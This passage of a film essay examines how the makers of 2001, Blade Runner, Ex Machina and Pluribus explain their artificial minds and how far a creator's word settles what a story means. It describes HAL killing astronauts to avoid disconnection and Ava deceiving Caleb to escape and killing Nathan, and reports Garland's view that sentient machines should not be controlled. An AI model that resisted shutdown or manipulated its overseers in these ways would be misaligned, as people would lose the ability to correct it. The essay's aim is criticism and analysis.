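| Clarke: conflicting orders | HAL makes no false report, so nobody plans to disconnect him | The original conflict ends, but HAL may still kill to avoid disconnection |
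| Kubrick: emotional crisis | The crisis comes when HAL next has to face a mistake | Nothing changes |
| Garland: pursuit of a goal | HAL kills only if the crew endanger the mission | HAL may spare the crew if he believes they can finish without him |

If Clarke's explanation is right, changing HAL's orders early would have prevented the disaster. Changing them late might have worked only if the astronauts had understood why HAL failed and dropped their plan to disconnect it. If Kubrick's explanation is right, the astronauts would have done better to persuade HAL that making a mistake is no disgrace.

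The last case in the table distinguishes Garland's HAL from one that fears disconnection. While only HAL knows the purpose of the mission, he has some reason to think that the mission depends on him. Once the astronauts know it too, a HAL that cared only about the mission might let them disconnect him, but a frightened HAL would still resist.

The film of *2010*, released in 1984, comes close to staging this test. HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, restarts him, and the astronauts need him to fire *Discovery*'s engines so that they can escape, although HAL will be destroyed. Chandra at first hides the reason for the launch. When he tells the truth, HAL thanks him and carries it out. The scene shows only what the storytellers thought such a machine would do, and it fits Clarke's explanation, as one would expect in an adaptation of his book. It goes further than the first novel, since HAL now accepts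 his own destruction.

### What the advisers changed

Kubrick took technical advice seriously, but what is known of it mostly concerns things other than machine emotion, so it lends little support to his view of that subject. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, recalled his part in interviews recorded in 2011, more than forty years later. In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, he says Kubrick first came to ask about computer graphics, which Kubrick hoped to use for much of the film. Kubrick found that animators could do better, and artists drew the ship's computer displays by hand.

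Kubrick also asked whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. Minsky expected their voices to be good but doubted that they would understand much of what they were saying. In the film, HAL both speaks fluently and understands speech. The plot depends on that understanding, because HAL learns what the astronauts are saying by reading their lips.

Minsky had little chance to influence HAL's motives. In *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, he says Kubrick wouldn't tell him the plot, so he knew little about HAL except that the film would include an intelligent machine. The same interview describes a preview at which a visitor didn't recognise the black tetrahedron that Kubrick was then using as the alien object. Kubrick replaced it with a slab because he wanted nothing on screen that people wouldn't understand. In *I created part of "2001"*, Minsky (2011) says he was involved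 for about three days and claims one visible contribution, the mechanical hands on the pods, which he says Kubrick built exactly as Minsky had sketched them on an envelope. The pod that kills Frank has hands of this kind.

IBM, which advised on equipment for the film, objected to risks to its reputation but not to the plot. In September 1965 Kubrick sent his colleague Roger Caras a memo about finding a computer expert, reproduced in Cinephilia & Beyond's *We are badly in need of a mad computer expert*. According to Abrams, he wanted the expert to help with dialogue and jargon. By August 1966, when he had finished filming the actors, Kubrick was worried that IBM might not know that the story was about a "psychotic computer". Caras replied that he had told the company HAL would cause human deaths, and that it had no objection as long as the film didn't link its name to the equipment failure.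 Abrams adds that IBM later demanded the removal of its logos from *Discovery*'s instrument panels and advised its employees not to see the film.

Kubrick told Kohler he wanted realism because accurate details built up "dramatic credit with the audience", which made people readier to accept the speculative parts. He also said there wasn't a great deal to question in the film. The experts he had consulted agreed about space stations and lunar bases, and he reported a general consensus among computer experts about ultra-intelligent machines. A viewer who rightly trusted the film's depiction of spacecraft could easily extend that trust to HAL's nervous breakdown, for which Kubrick had much less support.

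### HAL among AI researchers

Garland's interviewer says that *2001* is the favourite film of most leading AI researchers over about 40 or 50, and that it shaped their ideas of AI's goals and dangers, but he gives no count. There is firmer evidence that specialists took the film seriously as a forecast. *HAL's Legacy* (Stork, 1998), an essay collection published by MIT Press, examines HAL's abilities separately, with chapters on supercomputer design, fault tolerance, chess and synthetic speech. In a talk on the book, Stork treated the film as a set of claims about the real world, asking where its creators had been optimistic or pessimistic and whether anyone could build a HAL.

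While compiling the book, Stork told the reporter Julie Wurth that its main lesson was that the film-makers had been optimistic or the field had proved harder than expected (*HAL's abilities sometimes exceed computer reality*). That judgement dates from the 1990s, and today's language models can hold a conversation that would have impressed Stork's contributors. But this progress doesn't help to decide between Kubrick's explanation and Clarke's, because both men assumed that HAL could understand people.

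Dennett's contribution to the collection considers how a lawyer might defend HAL against a charge of murder. In law, a guilty mind requires purposes and beliefs but not emotions, so HAL could be guilty even without feelings. One defence is insanity, which fits the breakdown Kubrick described. Another is duress. HAL faced disconnection, which was reversible because Dave removed his memory modules without smashing them, but HAL may not have known that. Dennett also asks what a person would do if they believed the mission mattered more than anything else, which brings him close to Garland's view. Stork, introducing the essay in 2020, expected that for quite some time the guilty mind that mattered would be that of a human using AI.

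## Blade Runner: whether a director can settle what Deckard is

Kubrick and Clarke disagreed about why HAL kills, but both assumed he was a computer. The makers of *Blade Runner* (1982) disagree about whether their main character is a replicant, an artificial person who looks human. Harrison Ford plays that character, Rick Deckard, a "blade runner" who hunts replicants and may be one without knowing it. Ridley Scott directed the film, and Hampton Fancher and David Peoples wrote it, based on Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968).

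Ridley Scott says that Deckard is a replicant. Alex Garland likewise says that Ava, the robot in his film *Ex Machina*, is conscious, but Vince Gilligan won't say what his series *Pluribus* means. If a director can settle what Deckard is by saying so, a creator could presumably settle what any fictional machine feels in the same way.

### The Voight-Kampff test

Blade runners can't recognise a replicant by looking, so they use an interview called the Voight-Kampff test. As Open Letters Monthly's *Good and Bad Replications* explains, the test measures empathy through questions, usually about the treatment of animals. Early in the film, an examiner asks a man called Leon to imagine finding a tortoise in a desert, while a machine monitors Leon's eye for involuntary reactions. Leon, who is a replicant, shoots the examiner.

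The test assumes that humans feel empathy and replicants don't, and that empathy shows in the body before anyone can fake a response. It doesn't test for consciousness, so a replicant could be terrified of dying and still fail, and a human whose illness had dulled their emotions might fail too.

The film gives reasons to doubt the assumption about empathy. The Paris Review points out that Leon is one of a group of fugitives who care for one another, and that their leader, Roy Batty, saves Deckard from falling off a roof. The test may be good at finding replicants, but the police are wrong if they think that failing it means a person can't care about anyone.

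Nobody in the film tests Deckard to see whether he is a replicant. *The Parting of the Mist*, an essay arguing that he is one, notes that Rachael, a replicant he has tested, asks whether he ever took the test himself and gets no answer. He seems to have fallen asleep, so his silence is weak evidence. Deckard and the replicants he hunts all plainly have feelings, so the dispute isn't about that.

### The unicorn in three versions

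Preview audiences in Denver and Dallas saw a version in March 1982 with almost no narration and no happy ending. Their mixed response persuaded Warner Brothers to add narration and a happy ending, according to Rosenbaum's *The Actual Definitive Ultimate Director's Cut*. In the version that American cinemas showed that year, Deckard narrates the story and drives off into the countryside with Rachael at the end. He says she doesn't have the four-year lifespan of other replicants.

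Before leaving with Rachael, Deckard finds a small origami unicorn outside his flat, left by his colleague Gaff, who makes such figures throughout the film. *The Importance of the Unicorn* interprets the earlier ones as comments on Deckard: a chicken when he is reluctant to take the job, and a matchstick man with an erection when he is talking about Rachael. The unicorn could be another comment, perhaps that a life with Rachael is a fantasy. Deckard also learns from it that Gaff came to the flat and let her live. Nothing in the 1982 version connects the unicorn with Deckard's own mind.

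The 1992 Director's Cut removed the narration and the happy ending and added a short daydream in which Deckard, drunk at his piano, imagines a unicorn running through a forest. Collider explains why many viewers infer that he is a replicant. Deckard never seems to have told anyone about the unicorn, yet Gaff knows of it, and the company that makes replicants gives them false memories. Deckard has already shown Rachael that her childhood memories are implants by describing ones she had kept private, and Gaff appears to be doing the same to him.

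The 2007 Final Cut includes the full daydream and is the only version over which Scott had complete artistic control. For the 1992 version, he sent notes while someone else supervised the work.

The daydream makes it much more likely that Deckard is a replicant, but doesn't prove it. Gaff might have chosen a unicorn by chance, and a record of implanted memories wouldn't obviously include a drunken daydream. The fugitives also throw Deckard around easily, which is odd if someone built him to hunt them. In the 1982 version, the case that Deckard is human is simpler. Friend's principle is that audiences carry real-world facts into a story unless the work excludes them, and in the real world anyone who looks human is human. The principle is less secure here than usual because some characters in this story look human but are not.

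### What the makers have said

Scott has become more definite that Deckard is a replicant. In 1992 he told Entertainment Tonight that Deckard "could possibly be a Replicant", though he also wondered which model Deckard was and said that the origami had been a clue even in the first version (*'Blade Runner' Flashback*). By July 2000 he had said outright in a British television documentary that Deckard is a replicant (*EXTRA*, 2000). In 2007 he told the *New York Times* that Deckard "was always a replicant". Before the sequel came out in 2017, he told IGN that this had always been his "thesis theory" (quoted in JoBlo's *Blade Runner 2049 will reveal if Deckard is a replicant*).

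In 2021, however, Scott told the podcaster Marc Maron that his main reason for altering the film was an idea for a sequel in which Deckard would be a replicant able to have children. That makes "always" harder to accept, but other evidence suggests he had the idea that Deckard was a replicant during filming. SlashFilm's *Blade Runner's Big Unanswered Question Was Kept A Secret From Harrison Ford* quotes Paul Sammon, a journalist who was on the set. He says Scott added clues without telling Ford, who realised what was happening when they filmed the origami scene and shouted, "I thought we said I wasn't a replicant!" A cast member told *EXTRA* that the actors had known all along and that the studio was to blame for how the film was cut.

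Spike Magazine quotes Peoples as saying that Scott probably misread a closing narration Peoples had written, and then began announcing that Deckard was a replicant. In the narration, Deckard calls himself "a combat model" and Batty his "later brother". Peoples meant that, as people, the two were not so different.

Ford argued for years that Deckard was human. SlashFilm quotes his explanation to *Vanity Fair* that audiences needed someone on screen they could relate to as a human being. By 2017 his position was milder. Britt's *'Blade Runner 2049' Harrison Ford Replicant Debate Just Got Messy* reports that he told *GQ* the matter should remain a mystery. Then in 2023 he told *Esquire*, "I always knew that I was a replicant," and added that he had wanted to push back against it because a replicant would want to believe that it was human. Film Stories' *Harrison Ford U-turns on decades-long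 Blade Runner disagreement* treats this as a reversal, and it is hard to reconcile with Sammon's story, in which Ford believed that he and Scott had agreed Deckard was human.

Fancher has maintained that Deckard is human. A forum thread called *3x3* reposts an undated account of a panel at which he said, with Scott present, that Scott was "totally wrong" and that his idea was too complex. For Fancher, the film is about people who aspire to be something, fall short, and are unsure whether they are authentic. He added that whether Deckard is a replicant has to be an "eternal question". If this second-hand account is accurate, Fancher objected both to Scott's answer and to his giving one.

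### Three views of a maker's authority

Searle holds that the author's intention determines whether a text is fiction. Philosophers of art have given three main answers to the separate question of whether intention also decides what is true in the story.

W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley, in their essay "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), held that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a literary work. They argued that a poem shows whatever intentions the poet carried out, and that any he failed to carry out are facts about him rather than the poem. They imagined a reader writing to T. S. Eliot to ask whether a line in "Prufrock" alludes to John Donne, and argued that Eliot's reply would not settle the question, because critics don't answer such questions by "consulting the oracle". On this view, Scott's interviews have no more authority than a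 good critic's essay. The 1982 version gives viewers little reason to call Deckard a replicant, but the daydream in the later versions gives them a good one.

Actual intentionalists, including the philosophers Noël Carroll and Robert Stecker, think that the makers' intentions matter if they carried them out. A novelist can't make a character a spy by announcing it afterwards if nothing in the book supports it. So even if Scott wanted Deckard to be a replicant in 1982, he failed to make him one in the film that audiences saw. Scott had control of the 2007 version, and it included the daydream, so his intention counts there. But if he intended what he said in 1992, that Deckard "could possibly" be a replicant, then the film leaves the question open.

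Hypothetical intentionalists interpret a work by asking what an informed audience would most reasonably suppose its maker intended. In Jerrold Levinson's version, this audience knows the genre, the maker's earlier work and the public circumstances in which the work appeared, but the maker's own statements of intention don't settle the matter. In 1982 the audience would have known that Deckard is human in Dick's novel, and would have seen no daydream in the film to suggest otherwise. In 2007 it would have known that Scott had kept a daydream missing from the first release, and would have concluded that he wanted it to matter.

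| Position | 1982 version | 2007 version | Scott's interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wimsatt and Beardsley | Human, or no answer | Probably a replicant | Carry no special authority |
| Actual intentionalism | Not a replicant, as no such plan succeeded | A replicant, if Scott's intention is the one that counts | Are evidence of what he intended |
| Hypothetical intentionalism | Human | Probably a replicant, or deliberately uncertain | Do not decide the matter |

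The three views agree more than one might expect, because Scott's statements and the 2007 version both suggest that Deckard is a replicant. They would disagree if a diary turned up in which Scott wrote that he wanted the unicorn only because it looked beautiful. An actual intentionalist would then have to stop counting the unicorn as a sign that Deckard is a replicant. For the other two views the evidence would not change, since the diary would alter neither the film nor what the public could reasonably infer from it.

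Levinson also lets artistic merit help decide between hypotheses that fit the evidence about equally well, which could favour a human Deckard. The blogger bloodiedquill, in *Deckard Is Human*, argues that Batty's mercy means more if an artificial creature is behaving more humanely than a human being. That contrast disappears if Deckard is a replicant too. Ford's remark about what audiences needed is a similar argument. This is a good reason to prefer a human Deckard, but that reading still has to explain the daydream, which contributes less to the blogger's version of the story.

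Disagreement among the makers causes the most trouble for actual intentionalism, which has to say whose intention counts. The New York Sun's *Sir Ridley Gets It Right* mocks the idea that Scott decides because he is "the auteur, pal". A better reason to defer to him is that he controlled the 2007 version, but this gives him less authority over the 1982 version, where the studio's financiers had final control. If only intentions shared by the main makers count, the question has no answer for any version, because Scott and Fancher never agreed. Peoples's story matters less than it seems to, because even if Scott got the idea by misreading a script, he still intended it when he filmed it.

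Ford's change of mind makes no difference to what viewers see. An actor would play a man and a replicant who believes he is a man in much the same way, so Ford's performance fits both of his accounts.

### The sequels

In *Blade Runner 2049* (2017), which Denis Villeneuve directed from a script by Fancher and Michael Green, Deckard is thirty years older and hiding in Las Vegas. He and Rachael have had a child. None of this settles whether he is a replicant. Ageing would be surprising in a replicant with a four-year lifespan, but Rachael was an exception according to the 1982 narration, and Deckard could be another. The child proves that one replicant could reproduce, but not that the father was human.

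The *Blade Runner 2049* writers deliberately left open what Deckard is. Green told CinemaBlend, in *How Blade Runner 2049 Decided To Handle The Big Rick Deckard Question*, that the film was meant to allow "continued debate", and in *The Writer of 'Blade Runner 2049' Answers Our Burning Questions* he said, "There is no answer." He can say that of his own film, but it is hard to see why that should settle the question for the film Scott finished ten years earlier.

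The series *Blade Runner 2099* adds no evidence about what Deckard is. Its creator, Silka Luisa, said that the script never mentions him, according to The Direct's *Blade Runner 2099 Showrunner Confirms the Series Won’t Reveal If Harrison Ford’s*. In the series, whose eight episodes Prime Video released on 25 November 2026, replicants hunt humans, reversing the original arrangement, and a human fugitive called Cora poses as a replicant to survive (Infobae, *‘Blade Runner 2099’ llega a Prime Video con Michelle Yeoh*, 2026). Luisa raises a similar doubt about Cora. Ghosh (2026), in *Is Cora a replicant now?*, describes a finale in which Cora is badly hurt and then reappears looking different and apparently well, while a hand emerges from a pod in which replicants are reborn. This leaves viewers unsure whether Cora has become a replicant, whereas the doubt about Deckard is whether he has always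 been one.

### Real machines

If Deckard is a replicant, as Scott says, he is one more in a story that already had several, all with fears and attachments. The film portrays artificial people as conscious to the same extent whether or not Deckard is one of them. Whatever authority Scott has over the story, such as deciding that a character's memories are implants, it doesn't let him decide whether anyone could build such a character.

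Whether anyone could build a replicant depends on evidence about the actual world, and specialists argue about it using evidence from outside the film. In Boyle (2026), *Get a reality check on ‘Blade Runner’ and other AI visions*, the linguist Emily Bender says that there is no reason to believe the film's technological future is even possible. This is a strong claim that later discoveries could show to be wrong, but progress in language models wouldn't do much to refute it. Replicants are manufactured bodies of flesh and blood, and even if a chatbot turned out to be conscious, we still wouldn't know whether anyone could make such a body.

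## Ex Machina: a smile meant as proof of consciousness

The Voight-Kampff test in *Blade Runner* is meant to detect whether someone who looks human is artificial. In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina*, the examiner can see that Ava is a machine and must judge whether she is conscious. Garland thinks the film shows that she is conscious when, near the end, she smiles to herself with nobody watching. He has complained that many viewers took her for a cold or evil robot.

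The examiner is Caleb (Domhnall Gleeson), a young programmer who wins a week at the remote home of his employer, Nathan (Oscar Isaac), the founder of a search company. Over several interviews Caleb grows attached to Ava (Alicia Vikander), whom Nathan keeps locked up and intends to replace with a newer version. Caleb helps her escape. Ava and Kyoko, another of Nathan's robots, kill Nathan. Ava then covers her machinery with artificial skin from older robots, puts on a dress, leaves Caleb trapped in the building and flies away by helicopter.

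### A test with the machine in view

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person without seeing either, and the machine does well if the judge can't tell which is which. Caleb assumes he is running a Turing test and objects that he can see Ava. Nathan answers that if Caleb heard only her voice, he would take her for human. Nathan says the real test is to show Caleb that she is a robot and "then see if you still feel she has consciousness" (quoted in The New Atlantis). In Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*, Garland says he wrote a speech on this point after someone checking the script told him that a Turing test needs blind controls.

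Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, advised on the film, but he influenced it mainly through a book he had already written. A friend of Garland's thought, like the physicist Roger Penrose, that a proper understanding of consciousness would rule out sentient machines. Garland instinctively disliked this idea. While reading to keep up with his friend, he found Shanahan's *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, which treats consciousness as physical. The idea for the film came to him as he tried to follow such arguments. In Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), Shanahan says the script was about 95% finished when he first saw it and that he corrected only a few small phrases. He also wrote some code that appears on Caleb's screen and outputs the book's ISBN when run.

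Shanahan thought Nathan's line made an important philosophical point, and he named the idea the Garland test. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he says that an AI system passes if a human knows it is an artefact and still ascribes consciousness to it. He adds that passing doesn't establish whether the system is conscious. The test measures the examiner's reaction, so the same machine could pass with Caleb and fail with one of his colleagues.

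Caleb gradually begins to treat Ava as if she were conscious by spending time with her, not by taking notes and deducing that she is. Shanahan likes to think that this part of the film owes something to his book, which draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that words such as "conscious" get their meaning from how people use them in ordinary life. Shanahan concludes that it makes sense to ask whether a machine is conscious only if people can, at least in principle, meet it in a shared world. Ava easily meets this condition, but in 2024 he thought that the chatbots of the time did not, because they had no bodies.

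Chatbots can still pass the Garland test, since it requires only that somebody ascribes consciousness to them. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, claim that current systems have already passed it for a significant proportion of users. They cite polling in which about 10% of adults believed that AI was conscious, though the figure doesn't show how many reached that belief by talking to a chatbot. Knowing more about a machine may not prevent the reaction. In an experiment they cite, by Straten and colleagues (2020), children who learned that a robot lacked human psychological capacities trusted it less on some measures but felt just as close to it.

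Pollak and colleagues also distinguish a weak version of the test, in which the user knows only that the system is artificial, from a strong version, in which the user understands reasonably well how it works. Caleb's test is closer to the weak version, because Nathan shows him Ava's brain but explains little about it. In a third version, the anti-Garland test, the AI repeatedly denies being conscious and passes if the user believes it is conscious and lying.

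Nathan eventually reveals that he was running a second test, in which Ava had to escape by using Caleb. The NESS (2015), a neurologist's blog, praises this test but notes that a problem can often be solved in several ways, not all of which need consciousness. The second test also spoils the first. Because Ava's freedom depends on winning Caleb's sympathy, she would try to seem conscious whether or not she was.

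### How the film makes Ava seem conscious

Garland says in NPR's *More Fear Of Human Intelligence Than Artificial Intelligence In 'Ex Machina'* that the film's "trick" is to present something that is unmistakably a machine, then gradually take away the audience's sense that it is one, even though they can still see the machinery.

When Caleb first meets Ava, she has skin only on her face and hands. Large parts of her body are transparent, and a fine mesh follows the outline of a woman's torso. Mark Digby, the production designer, says in Dezeen's *Hard shiny surfaces are for the bad guys* that the film-makers wanted to confuse Caleb and the audience while reminding them that she was a robot. According to Robohub's *Ex Machina VFX Q&A with Andrew Whitehurst*, the effects team gave her machinery a believable distribution of weight and kept removing parts that seemed to have no function. When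 they 3D-printed the design for the laboratory set, the pieces fitted together. These details make it easier to believe that Ava's body could walk, but they aren't evidence of whether she has feelings.

Vikander decided how Ava would move. Garland says in Robinson (2015), *Alex Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina's questions*, that she avoided robotic gestures and gave a perfect version of what humans do. He thought the result felt both right and wrong, because real people aren't perfect. But the wrongness is slight compared with the effect of Vikander's face and voice, because the audience has had a lifetime of practice reading human faces and voices.

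Ava's moving parts make noises that are not quite those of gears or pistons, along with a pulse like a heartbeat. Garland wanted her sound to have a slightly "nursery" quality, to suggest innocence. The sound designer, Glenn Freemantle, told The Hollywood News that her noises partly disappear as her relationship with Caleb grows and she begins to wear clothes. This change is mainly for the audience, though clothes might muffle a motor a little. As Caleb comes to see Ava as a person, the film-makers turn down the sounds that would remind viewers that she isn't human.

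The audience therefore doesn't take quite the same test as Caleb. He can judge Ava only by her behaviour, while viewers also hear a soundtrack that guides them towards his conclusion. If they end up convinced that she is conscious, Freemantle's sound design is part of the reason.

### The smile

Just before Ava leaves the building, she looks back over her shoulder and smiles. In the interview from AI Podcast Clips, Garland argues that smiling about something when nobody is watching is the best indication of a person's inner state. He meant the smile as "evidence of Ava's true sentience" and as the answer to the film's test. He says it slightly bothers him that nobody has ever noticed.

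When Shanahan saw an early cut, he advised Garland to remove the smile because it was "too human", but Garland insisted on keeping it. Shanahan later told Y Combinator that he supposed Garland kept it because nobody would smile privately unless they were conscious just as we are. Shanahan was right that Garland meant the smile as proof of consciousness, but Garland doesn't think Ava's mind is just like ours. Garland told Robinson that she would have no unconscious motives, so if somebody asked her why she was angry, she would be able to tell them.

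The smile removes the doubt that Nathan's scheme creates. Nathan is dead and Caleb is behind a locked door, so Ava gains nothing by looking pleased. A viewer who has attributed all her charm to the escape plan needs another explanation for the smile.

However, Ava could smile when alone without feeling anything. If Nathan linked her face to an internal record of how well her plans were going, she would smile at this point whether or not she felt anything, just as a phone chimes when it finishes charging even if the room is empty. She could also have learned to smile alone from her training data, which Nathan secretly collected from people's phones. People often look at their phones when nobody else is there, so the recordings would have included solitary smiles. The smile is evidence of experience only if an Ava without experience would have been less likely to smile, and nothing in the film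 shows that this is the case.

The test would also be hard to repeat on a real machine. Somebody would have to see the smile, perhaps through a hidden camera, and a machine as shrewd as Ava might suspect the camera was there.

The cinema audience avoids this difficulty because Ava can't know about them. But Vikander knew she was playing a scene for a camera, and Garland kept the smile so that viewers would see it. They can still reasonably take it as sincere, since in drama the face of a character who is alone usually shows what she feels. That convention supports the conclusion that, within the story, Ava is pleased and so has an inner life. An engineer watching a real robot smile in an empty laboratory can't rely on that convention.

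### The cold robot and the missing shot

Garland thinks many people saw a tale about an evil robot who murders two men and has no empathy because she is a machine, and that some of them took her smile as gloating. But a robot that gloats has feelings, so an evil smile would be as good a sign of consciousness as a happy one. A lack of empathy wouldn't show that Ava feels nothing either, just as failing the Voight-Kampff test doesn't show that a replicant feels nothing. Garland also doesn't accept that she lacks empathy. In Den of Geek's *Why Alex Garland Changed the Ex Machina Ending*, he suggests that she may feel it for Kyoko even if she has none for Caleb.

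He considers Ava good, and explains her violence by comparing her to a teenage mugger. Someone whose friend had been stabbed would be angry with the attacker, but might judge him differently after learning that he was 15, had addicts for parents and had been an addict himself since he was ten. He applies the same reasoning to Ava, whose first experience of the world was imprisonment.

Some reviewers saw Ava as Garland feared. One at Rifters described her pretending to like Caleb as part of a "nefarious plan". Another, in File 770's *Ex Machina Probes the Mind Within the Machine*, thought the film was less about how bad robots can be than about how terrible people are. Conscious Entities' *Ex Machina* (2015) was undecided whether the film's lesson was to start treating AIs with respect or to beware of attractive robots that are "dead inside". Both lessons are claims about the real world, and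 they contradict each other. Neither Garland nor Shanahan had counted viewers, but Shanahan's impression in 2017 was that they were leaning towards seeing Ava as conscious in a straightforward way, which is almost the reverse of Garland's complaint.

Garland now says this reaction is part of the reason the film lacks a shot that was in the script. The shot was from Ava's point of view as she talks to the helicopter pilot. Shanahan remembers the script describing waveforms and fluttering facial-recognition vectors, with a note that it was utterly alien. In the finished film, the audience watches the conversation from a distance and can't hear it.

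Vikander and Isaac described the shot in 2015, in Den of Geek's *Ex Machina Had a Freaky Alternate Ending*. Vikander recalled that the pilot had a line, and that the audience would have seen his face moving but heard only pulses and sounds, because that is what Ava reads. Isaac thought the shot would make viewers think Ava had been lying, but then reconsidered, since experiencing the world differently doesn't mean lacking consciousness. Their interviewer was more alarmed, and concluded that Ava had never been communicating with Caleb in the way he supposed. Isaac thought the shot was removed because maybe it "just didn't work in the cut".

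Garland's account, five years later, partly agrees with Isaac's. He filmed the shot and added rough effects, and felt it didn't look right. But he also called it "a bit cute" and too leading, and said it would have made viewers who already thought Ava cold more certain of it. That last reason must be partly hindsight, because he met those viewers only after the film came out.

Showing Ava's experience as waveforms and vectors would have made her seem less conscious, because she would have resembled a device. A shot from a character's point of view normally implies that things look some way to her, but films also use such shots for devices. This script opens with Caleb as his computer's webcam sees him, with recognition boxes around his face, and nobody supposes that the webcam has feelings. Without the waveforms and vectors, viewers have to imagine Ava's experience from their own, as Friend's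 account of fiction would predict. Cutting them probably kept Ava from seeming cold by making her seem more human than Garland thinks she is.

### Two triangles and a disc

When the podcast's interviewer asked Garland whether something that appears conscious must be conscious, he said no. He could easily imagine people building a machine that seemed convincingly conscious even though they knew it was not. He thought humans would be particularly bad judges of this because they are so quick to project sentience, as when someone feels that a malfunctioning computer is being malevolent. His answer is sensible, but it weakens his argument about the smile, which relies on viewers to recognise sentience in a face.

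*An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) shows how readily people describe things as if they had minds. The researchers made a silent stop-motion film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Three groups of undergraduate women each watched the film twice.

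The 34 people in the first group only had to write down what happened. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, but she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the movements as the actions of living beings, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

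Heider and Simmel told the 36 viewers in the second group to treat the shapes as people and asked them questions about the film. The answers show how closely these viewers agreed, but not that people see minds unprompted. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. Half thought the triangles were two men fighting over a woman, and 33 said the disc went into the house to hide or to protect itself.

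The third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. The large triangle, the bully of the forward version, was a prisoner in one story, and the other two had come to kill him. In another, he was a father who hardly fought back when his wife attacked him.

Garland noticed that people's reactions to *Ex Machina* similarly depended on what they brought to it. Viewers will probably take Ava's smile as relief if they see her as a prisoner and as triumph if they see her as a schemer. Heider and Simmel had remarked that earlier research on facial expressions convinced readers that a face by itself reveals little and that the situation matters. Viewers have the whole film to help them interpret Ava's brief smile.

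Heider and Simmel's experiment shows how little people need before they describe something as having a mind, but not how little they need before they believe it has one. A woman who writes that a triangle is angry need not believe that cardboard can be angry. Heider and Simmel themselves used words such as "chases" and "fight" to summarize the film, because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. Similarly, anyone who calls Ava happy may be stating only what is true in the story.

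### What Garland says about real machines

In 2015 Garland told Robinson that he didn't want to specify whether Ava has an emotional life or only pretends to, but in the later podcast interview he said plainly that she is conscious. Whether that settles the matter depends on how much authority a director has over a story, as it did with Deckard.

He is more cautious about real machines. He told Robinson that robotics was nowhere near Ava's level and that he didn't know what consciousness a machine might have. He suspected that a self-aware machine would exist one day and that people would find its mind hard to understand, as they do a dog's. The film isn't evidence for this prediction, because it assumes that such a machine is possible.

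He told Scientific American that it was perfectly reasonable to call AI potentially dangerous, and he compared it to nuclear power. He also said that sentient machines would have rights and that people shouldn't try to control them. In January 2015 a group of AI scientists had signed a letter in which, as he summarised it, they promised to make sure that AIs do what people want. He could agree with that only if the machines were not self-aware.

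This is a conditional claim, and it could be true even if no machine ever feels anything. But acting on it requires a way to tell which machines are sentient. Letting Ava go would be reckless if she felt nothing and were only dangerous, and keeping her locked up would be cruel if she could suffer. Garland has said that appearances can't decide the matter and that people are poor judges of them. Shanahan would want to know how the machine works as well as how it behaves. The film's only account of how Ava works is her brain, a lump of gel. Shanahan told Y Combinator that it had to be science fiction because nobody knew how to make anything like her.

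## Pluribus: read as a story about AI against its makers' account

No machine in *Pluribus*, a series that began on Apple TV in November 2025, has a mind, but many critics and fans soon took it for a story about chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its makers say they didn't put that subject there. Vince Gilligan, who created the series and, before that, *Breaking Bad*, says he wasn't thinking of AI when he had the idea, but he refuses to tell those viewers that they are wrong.

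### A world that wants to please Carol

In the first episode, astronomers pick up a radio signal that encodes an RNA sequence. Scientists reproduce it, a laboratory rat bites one of them, and the resulting virus joins almost all of humanity into a single mind known as the Others. Each body can draw on everyone's memories and skills. Stuff's *Vince Gilligan's Pluribus tap fears about AI* (2025), an essay by a film lecturer, mentions a restaurant waitress who pilots a jetliner and a nine-year-old boy with the knowledge of a gynaecologist. The Others are content and refuse to harm any living thing, although more than 886 million people died when the virus took hold.

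Thirteen people are immune, including Carol Sturka (Rhea Seehorn), a bad-tempered novelist in Albuquerque whose wife, Helen, died that day. The Others try to give Carol whatever she wants and send her a companion called Zosia (Karolina Wydra). They also intend to make her one of them once they work out how.

The technology writer M.G. Siegler (2025), in *'Pluribus' as AI Allegory*, found the Others an almost perfect match for language models. They have absorbed all human knowledge without anyone's permission, and they smile as they give bland, apparently accurate answers to questions. TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living* compares their manner with the greeting on ChatGPT's home page, "What can I help you with?"

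Other viewers pointed to particular scenes, several of them in the third episode. Angry about a power cut, Carol sarcastically asks for a hand grenade, and Zosia later brings one to her house. Over drinks there, Zosia explains unprompted where the word "vodka" comes from. Looper's *A Writer For Apple TV's Pluribus Has Already Accepted Defeat* likens this to a chatbot's informative but unwanted digressions. Carol, assuming the grenade is fake, then primes it, and the explosion injures Zosia. Another member of the Others apologises to Carol for getting her request wrong. When she asks whether they would give her an atomic bomb too, they say yes, and she has one delivered in the last episode of the season.

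### How the resemblance arose

Press coverage often treated Gilligan's denial as settling whether the series is about AI. Looper calls the age of his idea the easiest way to debunk that claim, and The A.V. Club's *Vince Gilligan includes "This show was made by humans" disclaimer* reports that he has sworn the series isn't about AI. His statement to Polygon, as Stuff quotes it, was narrower. He said he wasn't thinking of AI because he had the idea eight or ten years earlier, but he also said, "I'm not saying you're wrong."

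The date helps explain how the resemblance arose. It affects what the series means only if that meaning depends on what Gilligan had in mind, and it is irrelevant to whether real chatbots behave like the Others.

Gilligan traces the idea for *Pluribus* to wondering what would happen if everyone in the world were suddenly very nice to him, according to TIME's *Vince Gilligan Is Breaking Good*. He was probably walking around Burbank in 2016, on a lunch break from *Better Call Saul*. The production dates support his account, since Apple bought the series in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

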